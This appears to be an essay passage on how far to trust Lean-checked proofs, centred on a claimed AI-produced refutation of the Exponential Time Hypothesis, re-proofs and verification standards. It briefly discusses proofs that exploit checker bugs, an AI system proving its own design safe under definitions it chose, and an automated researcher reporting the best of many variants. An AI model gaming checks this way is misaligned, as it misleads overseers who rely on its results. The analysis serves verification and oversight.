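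A proof may lack a Lean file even though no one doubts it. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of a classic theorem about randomized algorithms. Claude could formalize its clever step, a short argument about probabilities, without much difficulty. The Lean proof had to treat short inputs separately, because the argument needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be below 1, which fails for every n from 2 to 9 when k = 3.

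The hard part was proving that a computer can combine some strings of bits and take the "or" of the results in a reasonable time, which Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention on paper. Proving this for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, takes a lot of Lean code. One of the October results, that randomness doesn't help algorithms that use very little memory, had no Lean proof when OpenAI released it, but OpenAI had posted one by the time Fortnow published.

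By this calculation, formalizing a theorem that people have already proved is relatively safe, because v is high. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta reports that his argument grew to more than 500 pages and had been formally verified by 10 November 2026. Few mathematicians would suspect an exploit in that verification. The same article reports that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Given those errors, a Lean proof with a small, unmeasured chance of being fake compares fairly well with an ordinary paper.

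### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, together with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

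OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, however small. "Eventually" is a long way off. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

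Nobody can corroborate the result by running the algorithm. The day after the release, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the paper's own settings, the best version tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. On every input that anyone could test, the new algorithm therefore does the same thing as the old brute-force search, so all the evidence has to come from proofs.

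That evidence arrived quickly. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own paper. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, giving up the best bound for clarity. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported Anthropic's paper and the two simpler proofs on 28 October. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof himself but considered the hypothesis "toast" and recommended starting with O'Donnell's version.

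Such a re-proof is strong evidence that the original proof is genuine. For the conjecture in the table, acceptance by one checker left odds of ten to one against a genuine proof. Suppose that a person who tries to simplify a genuine proof succeeds half the time. An exploit contains no idea about 3-SAT to simplify, so suppose that a person who starts from one ends up with a convincing proof only once in 10,000 tries. A successful re-proof then multiplies the odds by 5,000, to 500 to one in favour, or a probability of 99.8%. These numbers are invented too, but the evidence would be strong under any sensible choice of them. A second kernel that accepts one exploit in fifty multiplies the odds only by 50.

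Proving a result again independently also guards against mistakes in the formal statement, which checking the same proof with extra kernels can't do. O'Donnell was proving the claim as complexity theorists understand it, so his proof would stand even if the Lean statement had been wrong.

However, people who simplify a paper may copy a subtle mistake from it. The Lean proof protects well against this, since the kernel checks the small steps that readers skip. The kernel and readers tend to miss different errors, so a result that has passed both is much safer than one that has passed the same kind of check twice. A second simplified proof adds less than the first, because its author started from the same paper.

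Fields have often managed with less corroboration than this. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced. But he gave up on fully understanding some of the most important proofs in his own field and had to trust the authors and other readers. One was the original proof of the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few random places. As a student, he once checked every step of a difficult manuscript, which Lean could have done for him, but had no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for it.

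A false refutation that exploited the checker would have caused researchers to waste effort. They had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, for example that no algorithm for finding k mutually connected points in a network does much better than trying all groups of k. Those results may well be true, but they have lost this support, and people will now look for other arguments for them or for faster algorithms.

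OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study the October 26 results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams took on the study of the refutation. Most of the 372 earlier problems won't get that sort of attention, so for many of them the Lean file will remain the best evidence.

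### What the Lean community asks for

Lean users had anticipated this. By December 2025, outsiders were starting to offer Lean files as proof that they had solved famous problems, and some of the files didn't compile. That month, in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked for clear guidance on what counts as a Lean proof of an open problem, thorough testing of comparator before anyone urgently needed it, and agreed formal statements of the target theorems.

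Rute was willing to accept an extra axiom in a proof if it stood for a known result that was too hard to formalize. But he thought each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Taken literally, that means ten of them would make it about a thousand times as hard.

The mathematician Elliot Glazer wanted a simpler tool for the public, a website with one text box. Anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the site would show either a congratulatory message or the first error. He recognized that a kernel bug could cause the site to accept a false proof, and that the site would have to process whatever strangers typed into it. He also worried about journal referees. If a paper relies on Lean to verify a technical lemma, about the best advice for its referee was to consult a Lean expert.

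Timothy Chow argued that a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture is much easier to assess than the claim that Lean has validated some theorem in a preprint. Many people have studied the conjecture's statement, while a referee of the preprint has to work out alone whether the formal theorem matches the written one. He suggested setting such preprints aside for the time being, ten months before OpenAI released hundreds of them.

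The October catalogue supports his point. Its quasi-Riemann result is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves what Leech and colleagues call "little room for rigging". Someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. The Xena blog found that the Lean code for some other results doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and those results are less famous.

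Rute got much of what he asked for. At the time he thought comparator was at best in beta and wasn't sure anyone used it. By August, OpenAI was shipping comparator challenge files with its results, and that summer's kernel bugs had tested the tool severely. Agreed statements are coming more slowly. Joseph Myers pointed out that *Formal Conjectures* had over 4,000 lines of supporting material that belonged in Mathlib, where more people would use the definitions and notice mistakes. Boris Alexeev thought mistranslated statements were the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat, and wanted the community's guidance page, "Did you prove it", to name the problem explicitly.

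These standards are the same for every claim, but the calculation suggests they should vary. A routine lemma is safe enough after one good check, and requiring five kernels to check it wastes effort better spent on surprising results.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

| | What the kernel checks | What it leaves to people | Cost of accepting a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | A proof of a formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one | Wasted work, and withdrawal of whatever depended on it |
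| Verified software | A theorem about a program | Whether the theorem covers what users need, and whether the running program matches | Crashes or break-ins before anyone repairs the program |
| Safety of a deployed system | A theorem about a mathematical model of the system | Whether the model still matches the system | Harm caused by whoever finds the mismatch |

With the figures for the routine lemma, one accepted proof in about 9,000 is fake. A mathematician who uses a single such lemma can live with that. Now suppose a security system relies on 1,000 separately proved components, each with the same small doubt. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one proof is fake is

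1 − (1 − 1/9,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10.5%.

An attacker needs only one fake proof, provided it hides a real flaw. A library of 1,000 theorems has the same 10.5% chance of containing a fake, but most of its readers depend on a few theorems and will never use the fake one. A long proof that uses all 1,000 is as exposed as the security system, because a single fake can invalidate it.

Mathematicians can also retract their mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three papers within days, and the harm was presumably limited to wasting some readers' time. A software company can fix a fault, as Lean's developers did with the one the lean-zip test exposed, but it can't undo any damage already done on users' computers.

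Safety proofs have another disadvantage, unrelated to the proof checker. The theorem may be valid, but people keep changing the system it describes, and attackers try things that the designers left out of the model. Because safety is a claim about every input, an attacker needs to find only one such difference between the model and the real system. Theorems about prime numbers have no comparable adversary after publication.

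Whoever supplies a safety proof may also have chosen the formal model and definitions it relies on. Chow gave the example of a government that offers a security proof to persuade others to adopt its strange new encryption method. The government has almost unlimited expertise, but it doesn't need a kernel bug if it can choose a definition of "secure" that leaves out the attack it has in mind. The same applies when an AI system proves that its own design is safe. The reader should check the model and definitions first, and shouldn't let the system being judged write them.

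### Machine-learning research, where most claims are empirical

An automated AI researcher will mostly make empirical claims, such as that a training method improves models or that a safety technique reduces cheating. Kang and Kim argue that such claims cannot have the kind of verifier that proofs have. A kernel can settle whether p is a proof of σ, and a computer can settle whether a program returned a given output within a given number of steps, because both answers follow from definitions. The true rate at which a model cheats is a fact about the world that researchers have to estimate from data.

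Part of the reasoning can still go through Lean. Suppose a model answers 87% of 10,000 test questions correctly. If the questions are independent random draws from some population, a standard theorem called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error, at 95% confidence, of

√(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014,

so the true rate is probably between about 85.6% and 88.4%. Lean can check the inequality and the arithmetic. It can't check that the questions were random draws, that next year's users will ask similar ones, or that the model hadn't seen the answers in training. Someone could write the random-draw assumption into Lean as an axiom, and the kernel would accept everything that followed. Kang and Kim object to exactly this step, because an assumption about the data is then doing the work of a mathematical axiom.

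Some results in machine learning are mathematical, such as a proof that a training algorithm converges or that a faster piece of code always gives the same output as a slower one. An automated researcher can have these proofs checked like any others. But a theorem about speed may be no use to an engineer. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is provably faster than would be possible if the hypothesis were true, yet it saves no time on any existing input. Researchers still have to train models with a new method to find out whether it trains them faster.

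The formula v/(v + e) also applies to experiments, but e is much larger. Suppose one idea in ten is a real improvement, real improvements always pass the test, and a useless idea passes by luck 5% of the time. Then v is 0.1, e is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and 69% of the ideas that pass are real. If the AI tries 20 variants of each idea and reports the best, a useless idea has a 64% chance of passing at least once, and the share of passing ideas that are real falls to about 15%.

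This is search pressure on a checker whose errors come from chance and limited data, so nobody can harden it the way developers harden a kernel. Rerunning the single reported variant on fresh data serves as the second checker. If useless ideas again pass 5% of the time, the share of real improvements among those that pass rises to 78%. The AI must not have access to the fresh data before the rerun, and the data can be used this way only once.
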